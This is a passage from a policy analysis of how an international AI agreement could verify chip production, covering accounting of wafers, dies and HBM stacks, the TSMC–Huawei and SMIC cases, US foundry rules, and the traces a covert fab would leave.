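If 1,000 of the 25,000 wafers a plant processes each month are secretly accelerators, p is 4%, and inspectors would need to examine about 75 wafers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the plant processes 100,000 wafers and the same 1,000 are accelerators, inspectors would need to examine about 300. Even if the examination ruins the wafers, the plant loses only a small share of its output. The formula assumes that inspectors can choose from every wafer in the building and can recognise an accelerator when they see one.

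### Memory stacks and finished packages

The next place to count is the packaging hall, where processors and memory come together. Inspectors could keep an account of HBM stacks:

missing stacks = opening stock + deliveries − stacks in finished packages − stacks in failed packages − closing stock

The IAEA keeps similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors verify the figures through measurements, layout checks and surveillance (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year with a measurement error of 1% could lose 80 kilograms without anyone being sure. HBM is easier to account for because it comes in whole stacks, so the difference between the declared and counted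 totals should be exactly zero.

Failed packages are the most likely source of trouble. Suppose the small 5 nm-class plant sends 30,000 processors a month for packaging, with five stacks each. At the 98% yield that TSMC achieves, 600 packages containing 3,000 stacks would fail each month, and inspectors would need to see those packages. The draft treaty has a suitable rule for chips in data centres. Under that rule, broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission.

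A balanced account shows that every stack delivered to the hall went into a known package. It does not show that the memory maker declared all its stacks, so inspectors would also have to count stacks at the memory plants. It also does not cover memory stockpiled before the agreement, or accelerators that don't use HBM.

Each finished accelerator would then get an identity. Ordinary serial numbers are easy to copy, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours a secret cryptographic key inside the chip or a physical unclonable function, which uses tiny manufacturing variations as a fingerprint. Many AI chips already have some version of these features, but nobody knows how well they would resist a determined government. A secure identity would prove that a chip in a data centre is the one that left the packaging hall, but it would not help find chips that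 were never registered.

### Cameras, exits and the journey to the data centre

Cameras and seals would monitor a plant between inspectors' visits. The IAEA uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Each seal has a unique identifier and shows signs of tampering if opened. In a chip plant, cameras and seals would be most useful at the mask store, the scrap store and the final test station. Cameras would miss anything outside their view, so inspectors would also interview staff and audit inventories.

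Exit monitoring has a close precedent in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked similar from outside. Up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived near the plant and watched its gates, which the treaty allowed for thirteen years. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry one of these missiles, but they could not enter the plant.

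A plant that makes both phone chips and accelerators presents the same problem with much smaller objects. A missile stage is several metres long, whereas a carrier of 25 wafers is about the size of a small suitcase. The carrier can contain 1,500 dies as large as the H100's, or 750 working ones at a yield of 50%, so monitors would have to check parcels and people as well as lorries. An X-ray could easily distinguish packaged accelerators from phone chips, but would be poor at distinguishing one finished wafer from another.

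Someone has to account for accelerators from when they leave the packaging hall until a declared data centre installs them. For any transfer, the draft requires 14 days' notice, approval from the technical body and a chance for inspectors to watch. States would update their registers of chip clusters, with serial numbers, at least every 90 days. This stage deserves as much attention as the plants, because the accelerators smuggled into China went missing after their makers had shipped them.

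### Where to count

Article VI starts monitoring at fabrication, but the wafer line may be the wrong place for the main count. Most of its products are unrelated to AI, whereas nearly all HBM goes into accelerators. Outsiders also cannot reliably tell how many dies on a wafer work. If the small 5 nm-class plant reported a yield of 45% when the true yield was 50%, its records would omit 3,000 good dies a month.

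Packaging leaves much less room for such a lie. An operator who overstated the failure rate by one percentage point would gain only 300 accelerators a month, and would have to show inspectors 300 failed packages that it did not have.

If dies are counted late, a plant could send uncounted ones to a packaging hall that inspectors do not know about. Packaging is also the quickest of the main steps for a newcomer to copy. But a hidden hall would still need HBM, so the memory count most needs to be strict.

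This is harder in China than in South Korea. Most of the HBM3E chips that CXMT makes are unusable, so it could easily hide good ones among the rejects. Inspectors would have to retest samples of the rejects and watch the plant destroy them. They would still need to sample wafers to catch designs without HBM and to check that the number of processors is consistent with the packaging count.

### How the proposals compare

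Most published proposals focus more on tracking chips than on inspecting the plants that make them. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations, six include production tracking, and only three include fab inspections.

Two of the eight focus on how states could verify what AI chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in the chips to whistleblower programmes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assesses five families of agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The first three columns of the table follow the classification in *How to Catch a GPU*.

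| Proposal | Fab inspections | Production tracking | Chip registry | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Monitoring existing production "seems quite feasible" |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fab inspections: high, under 1 year. Secure chip identity: high, 1–3 years. Tracking materials and parts: medium, 1–3 years |
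| Wasil and colleagues | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Fab inspections depend on the host state's consent |
| Baker and colleagues | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence soonest; technical layers need more research |
| Harack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rules on data-centre computation: not verifiable today, verifiable after five years of serious effort |

The "not listed" entry for the draft treaty is a little misleading, since nobody could carry out Article VI without access to fabs. The feasibility ratings also measure different things. Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about verifying computations today because a state has to prove what its chips did without revealing its models and data. Inspectors at a plant only have to count and identify objects, which explains why the rating for fab inspections is much better.

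Even so, "under 1 year" is optimistic. The rating assumes political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports low confidence in most of its estimates. Experience under the INF Treaty suggests that inspectors can start quickly but their equipment takes longer. American inspectors reached Votkinsk a month after the treaty took effect in June 1988, but did not have a working X-ray scanner there until 1990.

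The proposals also imply different standards of accuracy. Baker and colleagues want to detect projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so their system could still work if a few hundred accelerators went missing. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a packaging hall that makes 30,000 accelerators a month would have to account for all but about 0.05% of them.

### Getting access

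Governments have stationed permanent inspectors at private plants before. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors present. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 requiring American companies to comply with it.

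Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could open TSMC's plants to inspectors without settling Taiwan's status. Beijing would be more involved than it is in the nuclear inspections, however, because the draft would make it one of the two governments in charge.

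The record of inspections at declared sites is good. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest systems for verifying nuclear non-proliferation, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and test bans. An earlier IAEA system that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker also notes that each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one. The IAEA's inspections, for example, began with research reactors and later extended to all of a state's nuclear facilities. Chip inspections could likewise begin at the few large packaging halls and memory plants before an agreement makes inspection compulsory.

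### Protecting trade secrets

Chipmakers have good reason to object to these checks. A Chinese inspector might pick up some of the practical knowledge behind TSMC's lead. Chinese firms worry that American officials who learned which machines SMIC depends on would know which exports to block. Harack and colleagues write more generally that the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may also make it less secure, and they call this trade-off the central political challenge for some agreements.

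Each check reveals something different, so each needs its own protection:

| Check | What inspectors could learn | A way to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Building and machines | Equipment and process sequence | Cover sensitive tools and screens; record only lithography machines |
| Wafer counts | Output and, with later counts, yield | Count carriers automatically and report monthly totals |
| Masks and samples | A customer's circuit design | Compare designs inside a sealed computer |
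| HBM and packages | Sales to each customer | Replace customers' names with codes |
| Exits | Volume of shipments | Set scanners to show only size and shape |

Some of these methods are old. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site facing a challenge inspection can shroud equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them.

The sealed computer is newer. Baker and colleagues propose machines that both sides can physically secure. A state could load sensitive files into such a machine, which would release only a short verdict. They intend these machines for checking AI models and data, but the idea would also suit chip designs. A plant could load the approved design and a scan of the mask or wafer, and inspectors would learn only whether they matched. Baker and colleagues list a very similar task, comparing a scanned chip layout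 with its design description, among the unsolved research problems.

Both sides would also have to trust the computer's own chips, which might come from TSMC or another company under inspection. This is less of a problem for comparing designs than for rerunning AI training, because the comparison doesn't have to be fast. An old, simple processor that experts from both sides had taken apart and examined might be good enough.

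Trade secrets are harder to protect from the inspectors themselves. Experienced chip engineers are best able to recognise a disguised accelerator, but they would also learn the most from visiting a rival's cleanroom. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors who see AI code live on site and have limited contact with home for a time, since the secrets may be out of date within months or a couple of years. Manufacturing knowledge stays useful for longer, so this isolation would protect it less well.

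Baker argues that secrecy was manageable even in nuclear arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because knowledge of TSMC's process could help SMIC make more of the chips that the agreement restricts, whereas knowing where a missile base is does not help a rival build missiles. Counting at memory plants, packaging halls and exits would avoid most of this risk, because it reveals sales figures but little about how to make a processor. Inspectors could then visit the cleanroom only for the initial survey, for random sampling and when the counts disagree.

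## Undeclared output from known plants

A declared plant could still supply a forbidden project. Its operator might make accelerators and leave them out of its reports, for example by recording working dies as scrap. It might also report the right number of chips but give a false customer or purpose, perhaps without knowing it was false. Smuggling is a separate problem, though people often confuse it with these two. Smugglers divert finished chips that the plant has reported correctly and shipped, so stricter checks at the plant would do little to stop them.

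| What happens | What is wrong in the plant's records | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported output | The number of chips | Counting wafers, dies and scrap |
| Falsely described output | The customer, design or purpose | Examining the design and following the chips to their user |
| Diversion after shipment | Nothing | Checking the chips in data centres |

Nobody has publicly documented a plant hiding accelerators from its production reports, largely because no treaty yet requires such reports. The best evidence comes from American export controls, which depend on similar declarations.

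### TSMC's dies for Huawei

Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories in 2020, when the United States tightened its controls on Huawei. But in 2023 and 2024, TSMC made the main processor die for Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the die as its own product and passed it on to Huawei. TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (August 2026). The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights found TSMC's die inside Huawei's processors.

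Estimates of the quantity vary. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites government officials who put it at more than two million dies and said that Huawei now had all of them. A report by the House Select Committee on China puts it at nearly three million. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei bought over two million dies through shell companies, and that TSMC made over three million in total for Chinese AI efforts, some of them legally. The committee's higher figure may therefore include chips made for other customers.

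The value of the order does not settle the matter. CSIS estimates that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer. If half worked, two million good dies would take 50,000 wafers at $10,000 each. A higher yield would give more dies for the same money. Either way, the order was tiny for TSMC, which can now process 50,000 wafers with about 0.15% of its two-year capacity.

Even specialists misjudged the scale at first. Later that month, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, wrote that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of advanced wafers from TSMC, which they considered few compared with SMIC's output.

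Two million dies are enough for a million Ascend 910Cs, which use two dies each. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of these accelerators survived packaging, which would leave 750,000. At 60% of an H100's performance, they would equal about 450,000 H100s. However, DeepSeek measured that performance when running models, and the chips are less suitable for training them.

TSMC's production count could have been accurate. An inspector who compared wafers entering and leaving the fab would have found none missing, because the false information was about the customer. A register of approved designs would have identified the die as part of an accelerator, and inspectors could then have asked which declared data centre would receive it. Inspectors who counted only at TSMC's packaging plants would have missed the dies, because Huawei had them packaged elsewhere.

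The discovery also depended on Huawei selling the accelerators. A covert government project would keep its chips, so TechInsights could not buy one and take it apart.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, responded with the foundry due-diligence rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025. Before 2025, a foundry could largely rely on the customer's description of a chip. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that an advanced logic chip made on a process of 16 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

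Under the original rule, the presumption could be overcome if the designer had approved or authorised status, or if either the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer transistors than a set limit. The basic limit was 30 billion, compared with 80 billion transistors in an H100, and higher limits were planned for chips without HBM. The rule also required foundries to submit quarterly reports and forms on how they had vetted some of their customers.

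Confirming a chip's transistor count is a better check than asking customers how they plan to use the chip, because someone other than the customer can verify it. But the transistor limit would be too high for a strict treaty. Nvidia's V100 has only about 21 billion transistors but is good enough to break MIRI's proposed training limit. The House Select Committee on China also warned that a Chinese designer could stay just under the transistor limit, leave out HBM and still get a chip faster than export controls allow. CSIS warned that an approved designer might secretly order chips for Huawei.

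The rule's legal force soon came into doubt. It specified which chips foundries had to treat as restricted, but the worldwide licence requirement for those chips came from another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that regulation. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this had accidentally removed the licence requirement on which the foundry rule depended. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, considered the law ambiguous and urged BIS to clarify it. As far as he knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule.

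The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The new rule also leaves foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to clear a chip whose designer lacks approved or authorised status. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the remaining ways depend on where the designer or its parent company is based. The Korean newspaper Electronic Times reported that BIS had sharply restricted clearance through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies in third countries (이, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 2026).

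The stricter presumption also affects ordinary products. TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to some Chinese designers, and the rule could disrupt supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). A treaty that presumed every advanced chip to be an accelerator would cause similar delays unless inspectors could clear the harmless ones quickly.

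### SMIC's wafer bridge

The second case concerns the boundary of a plant. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis described two SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between buildings. They considered the fabs one continuous cleanroom for production purposes, but American rules treated them as separate.

One building made advanced processors and was on the Entity List, the American register of companies and sites that need a licence to receive controlled goods. The other officially ran only older processes, so it could import many tools that suppliers could not send to the first. A wafer from the restricted building could cross to the other on the track for a step on one of those tools and then return.

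The analysts inferred that SMIC was using the bridge this way, but they did not say how many wafers had crossed it or which tools had processed them. The case therefore proves that the legal boundary was a poor guide to the physical plant, but it does not establish how much SMIC gained from using the bridge. SMIC had no duty to report its output to Washington, so this was not undeclared output in the treaty sense.

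Tools that moved permanently are better evidence that the boundary was useless. Industry sources told CSIS that two companies, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American equipment after promising to use it only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. They had too few customers to use it all, so they sold some to SMIC. The sale, which also included tools from a Huawei fab in Dongguan, was complete by early 2025. SMIC had been making about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and expected to reach 50,000 by the end of that year. The sources are anonymous, but they describe actual transfers, whereas the bridge shows only that transfers were possible.

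An inspector inside either building would have noticed the track almost immediately. US officials had no such access. According to a congressional letter that the House Select Committee on China quotes, they need permission from the Chinese authorities to check on exported equipment, getting it can take weeks or months, and Chinese security personnel escort them. By then, a company could have moved a tool or stopped using the bridge.

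A treaty could avoid the problem by defining a plant as all the buildings that wafers can move between without passing an inspector's counter. The two SMIC fabs would then be one declared plant, and inspectors would count what left either building. If the agreement had to treat them separately, inspectors would need an automatic counter on the bridge. At 25 wafers per carrier, 1,000 wafers a month is only 40 carriers, which a person watching the track could easily miss.

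### How a small lie about yield hides 60,000 dies

Neither case involved a plant lying about how many of its dies worked. Such a lie would be easier to hide than extra wafers. Suppose a plant starts 20,000 accelerator wafers a month, each with room for 60 dies, and understates its yield by five percentage points.

| | True figure | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started per month | 20,000 | 20,000 |
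| Candidate dies | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Yield | 65% | 60% |
| Working dies | 780,000 | 720,000 |
| Scrap dies | 420,000 | 480,000 |

The operator now has 60,000 working dies a month that its records list as scrap. If they are H100-class dies, this is twice the output of the small 5 nm-class plant in the earlier examples. The operator has not started any extra wafers, bought a machine or used more electricity, so counting wafers would not reveal the false records.

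Inspectors could test a random sample of dies to estimate the true yield. For a sample of n dies and a yield of p, the 95% margin of error is about:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

They would have to test about 8,700 dies to estimate a yield of 65% to within one percentage point. That would expose the lie in the example, but an error of one percentage point is still 12,000 dies a month. Reducing the uncertainty to 1,200 dies would require testing about 500,000, over 40% of the month's production. Dies on the same wafer also tend to fail together, so a real sample would have to be larger.

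Inspectors can avoid estimating the yield by accounting for every die, including scrap:

missing dies = opening stock + candidate dies − working dies shipped − scrap dies destroyed − closing stock

The wafer layout gives the number of candidate dies. The operator would claim 480,000 scrap dies but have only 420,000 to show. The account must also include wafers that break during production, because each one contains up to 60 dies. If the plant broke 1% of its wafers and inspectors did not verify the breakage, the count would omit 12,000 candidate dies a month.

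As with CXMT's rejected memory, inspectors would have to retest some of the scrap and watch the plant destroy all of it. If 60,000 of 480,000 supposed scrap dies worked, a random sample of 23 would have a 95% chance of including at least one working die. If only 1% worked, inspectors would need to test about 300 for the same chance. They would need their own test equipment, or other equipment they could trust, because an operator that controlled the testers could make working dies appear defective.

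Deciding which dies count as scrap is harder than counting them. For example, a source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 Ascend 910B dies on each SMIC wafer worked fully, a yield of 20%, while the Financial Times reported a yield of about 40%. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have included dies that worked at reduced performance. At 20,000 wafers a month, the difference is 320,000 dies a month. A treaty would therefore have to require a separate count of partly working dies, because a forbidden project could use many that a commercial customer would reject.

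### Comparison with nuclear material accounting

The IAEA calls the difference between a plant's recorded and measured stock of nuclear material "material unaccounted for". The figure is rarely zero at a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, because some material sticks to pipes or goes into waste. Inspectors therefore have to judge whether the difference is too large to be an error. In 2003, Japanese officials acknowledged that the Tokai reprocessing plant had a shortfall of 206 kilograms, about 3% of the plutonium it should have separated since 1977 and enough for about 25 bombs by the IAEA's standard. They later attributed most of the shortfall to waste and radioactive decay, and no evidence of theft emerged.

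Dies and memory stacks come in whole units that are easy to count, so an unexplained difference of 60,000 would be strong evidence of cheating or very bad records. But a working die can look identical to a dead one, so an owner could declare working dies as dead, a problem that doesn't arise with plutonium. Inspectors would therefore need to test dies as well as count them.

They would also have to balance the accounts often. The 60,000 dies from one month, once packaged with memory, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours. With an annual audit, they would find the shortfall long after a project had used the chips.

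### The scale of diversion after production

The plant in the yield example would hide 720,000 dies in a year. For comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is 660,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 300,000 of those come from indictments and news investigations, and the rest is an allowance for undetected cases. One false customer at TSMC obtained enough dies for about 450,000 H100-equivalents.

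Detecting chips diverted after production requires checks beyond the plant. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. American agents and Singaporean police visited the company in June 2025, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026). The statement announced no charges, and the missing processors may not have gone to China. Even a perfect count at TSMC would not have revealed the gap of about 50,000, which appeared only when someone compared imports with the processors in data centres.

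### Whether known plants are the likelier route

A government that wanted secret accelerators would find a known plant attractive because the plant already has the machines, trained staff and a working process, and its deliveries and electricity use would surprise nobody. In the yield example, changing one number hides as many dies as two small secret fabs would make. The deception is also easier to deny, because a government could blame a yield discrepancy on bad records but could hardly explain an undeclared fab that way. Experience with export controls also suggests that known plants are an attractive source, since Huawei got its dies from the world's best-known foundry.

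None of these plants had continuous monitoring. TSMC relied on what its customer said, and no foreign inspectors were stationed at SMIC. Permanent inspectors with the counters, cameras and design checks described earlier would probably have caught both problems. Inspecting a known plant is also much easier than searching a whole country for a hidden one. Memory provides a second check, because 60,000 H100-class dies a month would need 300,000 HBM stacks.

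Continuous monitoring would have to be extremely accurate to close this route completely. If inspectors lost track of one die in a thousand at the example plant, 1,200 a month could disappear. A project that used these dies as they arrived would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 11 months. To stop the project, inspectors would have to notice that the 6,000 memory stacks it needed each month were missing, or find its packaging hall or data centre.

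Monitoring also takes time to set up, as it did at Votkinsk. Chip inspectors would need to install counters and agree on how to test scrap. Until then, a known plant would be a much more likely source of secret accelerators than a new one, which would take years to build. Once the counts of dies and memory worked well, a government could take at most a few accelerators at a time from its declared plants without serious risk of detection. A government that wanted tens of thousands a month would then have a much stronger reason to build a secret plant.

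## What an undeclared plant would need and the traces it would leave

A government that could no longer take accelerators from its declared plants might try to build a secret one. *How to Catch a GPU* holds that nobody could make frontier AI chips in secret today, because the plant would be too complex and too large, and expects this to remain true for some years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the weaker claim that covertly building a chip supply chain would be "very difficult", and suggests that international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt.

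If an undeclared plant is hard to hide but not impossible to build, inspectors still need to look for it. The word "frontier" also narrows the claim. A 7 nm-class accelerator is far from the frontier in 2026, but a few hundred of them could exceed MIRI's proposed training limit in three months.

Both claims assume similar things about a chip plant. It needs specialized machines that few firms sell, and those machines need constant servicing and fresh materials. It fills a large building, employs many skilled people, and takes years to build and tune. It also needs separate sources of HBM and advanced packaging. Each of these needs makes a plant harder to build and gives outsiders something to look for.

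### How small a useful plant could be

*How to Catch a GPU* gives no figures for the power, water or staff of a covert fab, but figures for commercial fabs allow a rough estimate of power and water. The small 5 nm-class plant in the earlier examples starts 1,000 wafers a month. If one of TSMC's Arizona fabs starts 25,000, simple scaling suggests the small plant would draw about 5 megawatts and use about 720,000 litres of water a day.

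The true power figure would be higher, because a plant needs at least one machine for every kind of step, however few wafers it processes, and its air handling runs day and night. Suppose 150 tools were enough. At 20 square metres of cleanroom per tool, as in the large new fab described earlier, the small plant's cleanroom would cover 3,000 square metres, less than half a football pitch. At about $6 million per tool, the average for a typical Intel fab, the equipment would cost roughly $900 million. The plant might use 10 to 20 megawatts of power and employ several hundred people.

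These are guesses, but even three times as many tools would fit in an ordinary-sized building. The claim about size is therefore much weaker than the claim about complexity. A plant with 4% of a commercial fab's capacity still needs nearly all the same process steps, and someone who knows how to run each of them.

### What each need could reveal

Wasil and colleagues distinguish methods that work without the suspected state's consent, such as satellites and spying, from methods that require it, such as inspections. The table adds the suppliers and other third parties whose help each method requires.

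| Need | Trace | Method | Who must cooperate | Likely false alarms | How far it works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special tools | Sales, serial numbers | Register of machines | Toolmakers and their governments | Resold, stored or scrapped machines | Far for EUV, less for DUV, poorly for other tools |
| Servicing | Spare parts, engineers' visits | Suppliers' service records | Toolmakers | Parts bought for stock, independent repairs | Far for EUV, poorly for domestic tools |
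| Gases, resists, wafers | Deliveries | Sales and customs data | Materials suppliers | Ordinary chip, display and solar plants | Poorly |
| Building | Construction, exhausts, utility buildings | Satellite images | Nobody | Ordinary chip plants | Finds candidates, but not what they make |
| Power and water | Large, steady use | Utility records, infrared images | Utilities, for their records | Data centres, other factories | Poorly |
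| Money | Large purchases | Financial intelligence | Banks | Subsidies for ordinary plants | Poorly |
| Skilled staff | Recruitment, unexplained moves | Employment and travel records | Employers, governments | Ordinary job changes | Gives leads |
| Secrecy among staff | Leaks | Whistleblowers, interviews, spies | Nobody, except for interviews | Rumours, malicious tips | Can expose a plant |
| HBM and packaging | Missing stacks, additional plants | Accounts of memory | Memory makers | Bad records, smuggling | Far outside China, less within it |
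| Somewhere to use the chips | Unregistered accelerators | Dissection | Whoever has a chip | Smuggled or diverted chips | Can prove that a plant exists, but not where |

### Machines, parts and materials

Lithography machines are the most useful tools to track, but the register would have to be almost perfect. At the exposure counts used earlier, the 5 nm-class plant would need about a sixth of the time on one EUV machine. A 7 nm-class plant of the same size would need about a quarter of the time on one of ASML's best DUV machines. The operator of either plant would want a spare in case of breakdowns, so inspectors who lost track of two machines could miss a whole plant.

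Such a register looks realistic for EUV machines, which ASML's engineers maintain. Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors who found an EUV machine at a site would have a good idea of what the site could make. DUV machines are harder to track because so many are in use. Inspectors would also have to see the remains of any machine its owner reported as scrapped.

Customs records can help reveal a trade that one side has misreported. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The mismatch is consistent with chip smuggling. Governments could compare records of chipmaking tools in the same way, provided that at least one of the two countries recorded the trade accurately. But the $3.2 billion gap in the server records is more than three times the estimated cost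 of the small plant's tools, and a smaller gap would be easier to overlook.

A machine can also move after a legitimate sale. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks some arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery, and Wasil and colleagues see it as a model for AI hardware. For chipmaking tools, the checks after delivery would matter most, and they would have to be much quicker than existing American checks in China.

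Materials are weaker evidence, because ordinary chip plants use the same ones and makers of displays and solar cells use many of the same gases. A supplier would hardly notice an additional 12,000 blank wafers a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Material deliveries would be more useful for checking a lead, since a delivery of EUV photoresist to an address without a declared fab would be hard to explain innocently.

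Spending would be an even weaker sign of an undeclared plant in a country with a large chip industry. According to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, a think-tank guide, the Chinese government has given the industry tens of billions of dollars in subsidies, so another billion for a small plant would not stand out.

### Buildings, electricity and water

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes surveillance for new fabs among its proposed controls. A state could begin satellite surveillance almost immediately, without any other state's agreement. Besides the building, the images might show rooftop exhaust equipment, chemical tanks, a nitrogen plant, water treatment and a substation. Together these features suggest a chip plant, but they do not show whether it makes accelerators or chips for washing machines.

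The Huawei-linked fabs that Patel and colleagues described in 2024 were ordinary industrial buildings that anyone could photograph from above, and the difficulty was finding out whom they served and what they would make.

Ordinary plants would also cause many false alarms. Suppose a country has 200 large industrial sites that could contain a fab, and one of them secretly does. If analysts flag 90% of fabs and 5% of other sites, they will probably flag the secret fab along with about ten ordinary sites. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors could visit all the flagged sites within a year, but would need more than a decade to visit all 200.

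A complete list of ordinary fabs, including those too old to make useful accelerators, would make the search easier because any unlisted building that looked like a fab would need an explanation. If the evidence pointed to a district rather than a particular building, inspectors would need broader access. The nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres. Such a search would be much more intrusive in an industrial city than at a remote test site.

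Electricity use is a poor way to find a plant this small, because many other sites also use a lot of power. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, and counts 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Many factories also run day and night. The suspected state controls its own grid data, so outsiders might have to steal it. The state could also generate the plant's power off the grid, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some naval reactors produce more than 100 megawatts. It also lists sensors that can detect underground construction, though these may not distinguish a fab from a car park.

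### Staff, leaks and espionage

Skilled staff may be harder to replace than machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of people have the expertise to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. It suggests confirming that these people are not working on covert projects. If a dozen experienced lithography engineers left their jobs and stopped appearing in public, other governments would have good reason to ask where they had gone.

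China's project to build an EUV machine suggests that such tracking can fail. The former ASML engineers on the project worked under false names, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), a summary of a Reuters investigation. Reuters still found out about the prototype eventually. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier, so the case is better evidence of what the public can learn than of what a determined government can.

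The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know and the time they have to keep quiet. If each of N people has a chance q of exposing the project in any year, and all act independently, then over t years:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)^(N × t)

If each of 500 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the secret each year, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 92%. If the yearly chance per person is one in ten thousand, it falls to 22%. Nobody knows the real chance per person for a secret chip plant, and it would depend heavily on the country. Most of the builders and many of the technicians might believe they were working on an ordinary fab, so they would have nothing to report.

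Governments can try to make insiders more likely to report an undeclared plant. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that pays people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers at Merrill Lynch received $83 million this way. But an engineer who exposed a state project would risk prison or worse, and might need asylum more than money. Regular interviews with staff at declared plants could help people who have no safe way to contact inspectors, as long as the inspectors choose whom to interview.

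In the discussion of AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's scenario, one person proposed dismantling the chip supply chain and then watching for new fabs. They thought governments could enforce this far more easily than limits on algorithms, because fabs and EUV machines are physical objects. They also put the chance that spies would uncover a covert AI project at over 70%, but this is one person's guess about AI projects in general. The scenario's own estimate of what China could hide covers chips diverted from known supplies, so it can't be used to estimate the odds of hiding a fab.

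### Memory, packaging and chips found in use

A secret processor plant would need a large supply of memory. The 5 nm-class plant's 30,000 accelerators a month would take 150,000 HBM stacks, or 1.2 million memory dies at eight per stack. If a wafer holds about 500 such dies and 60% of them end up in working stacks, the memory would take 4,000 wafers a month, four times as many as the processors. A government that wanted to keep the whole supply chain secret would therefore have to hide a memory plant bigger than the processor plant, as well as a packaging hall.

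High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a bottleneck even for Huawei, which does not need to hide its production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. If inspectors could account for every new HBM stack, a secret processor plant would have to use old stacks, slower memory or a design without HBM.

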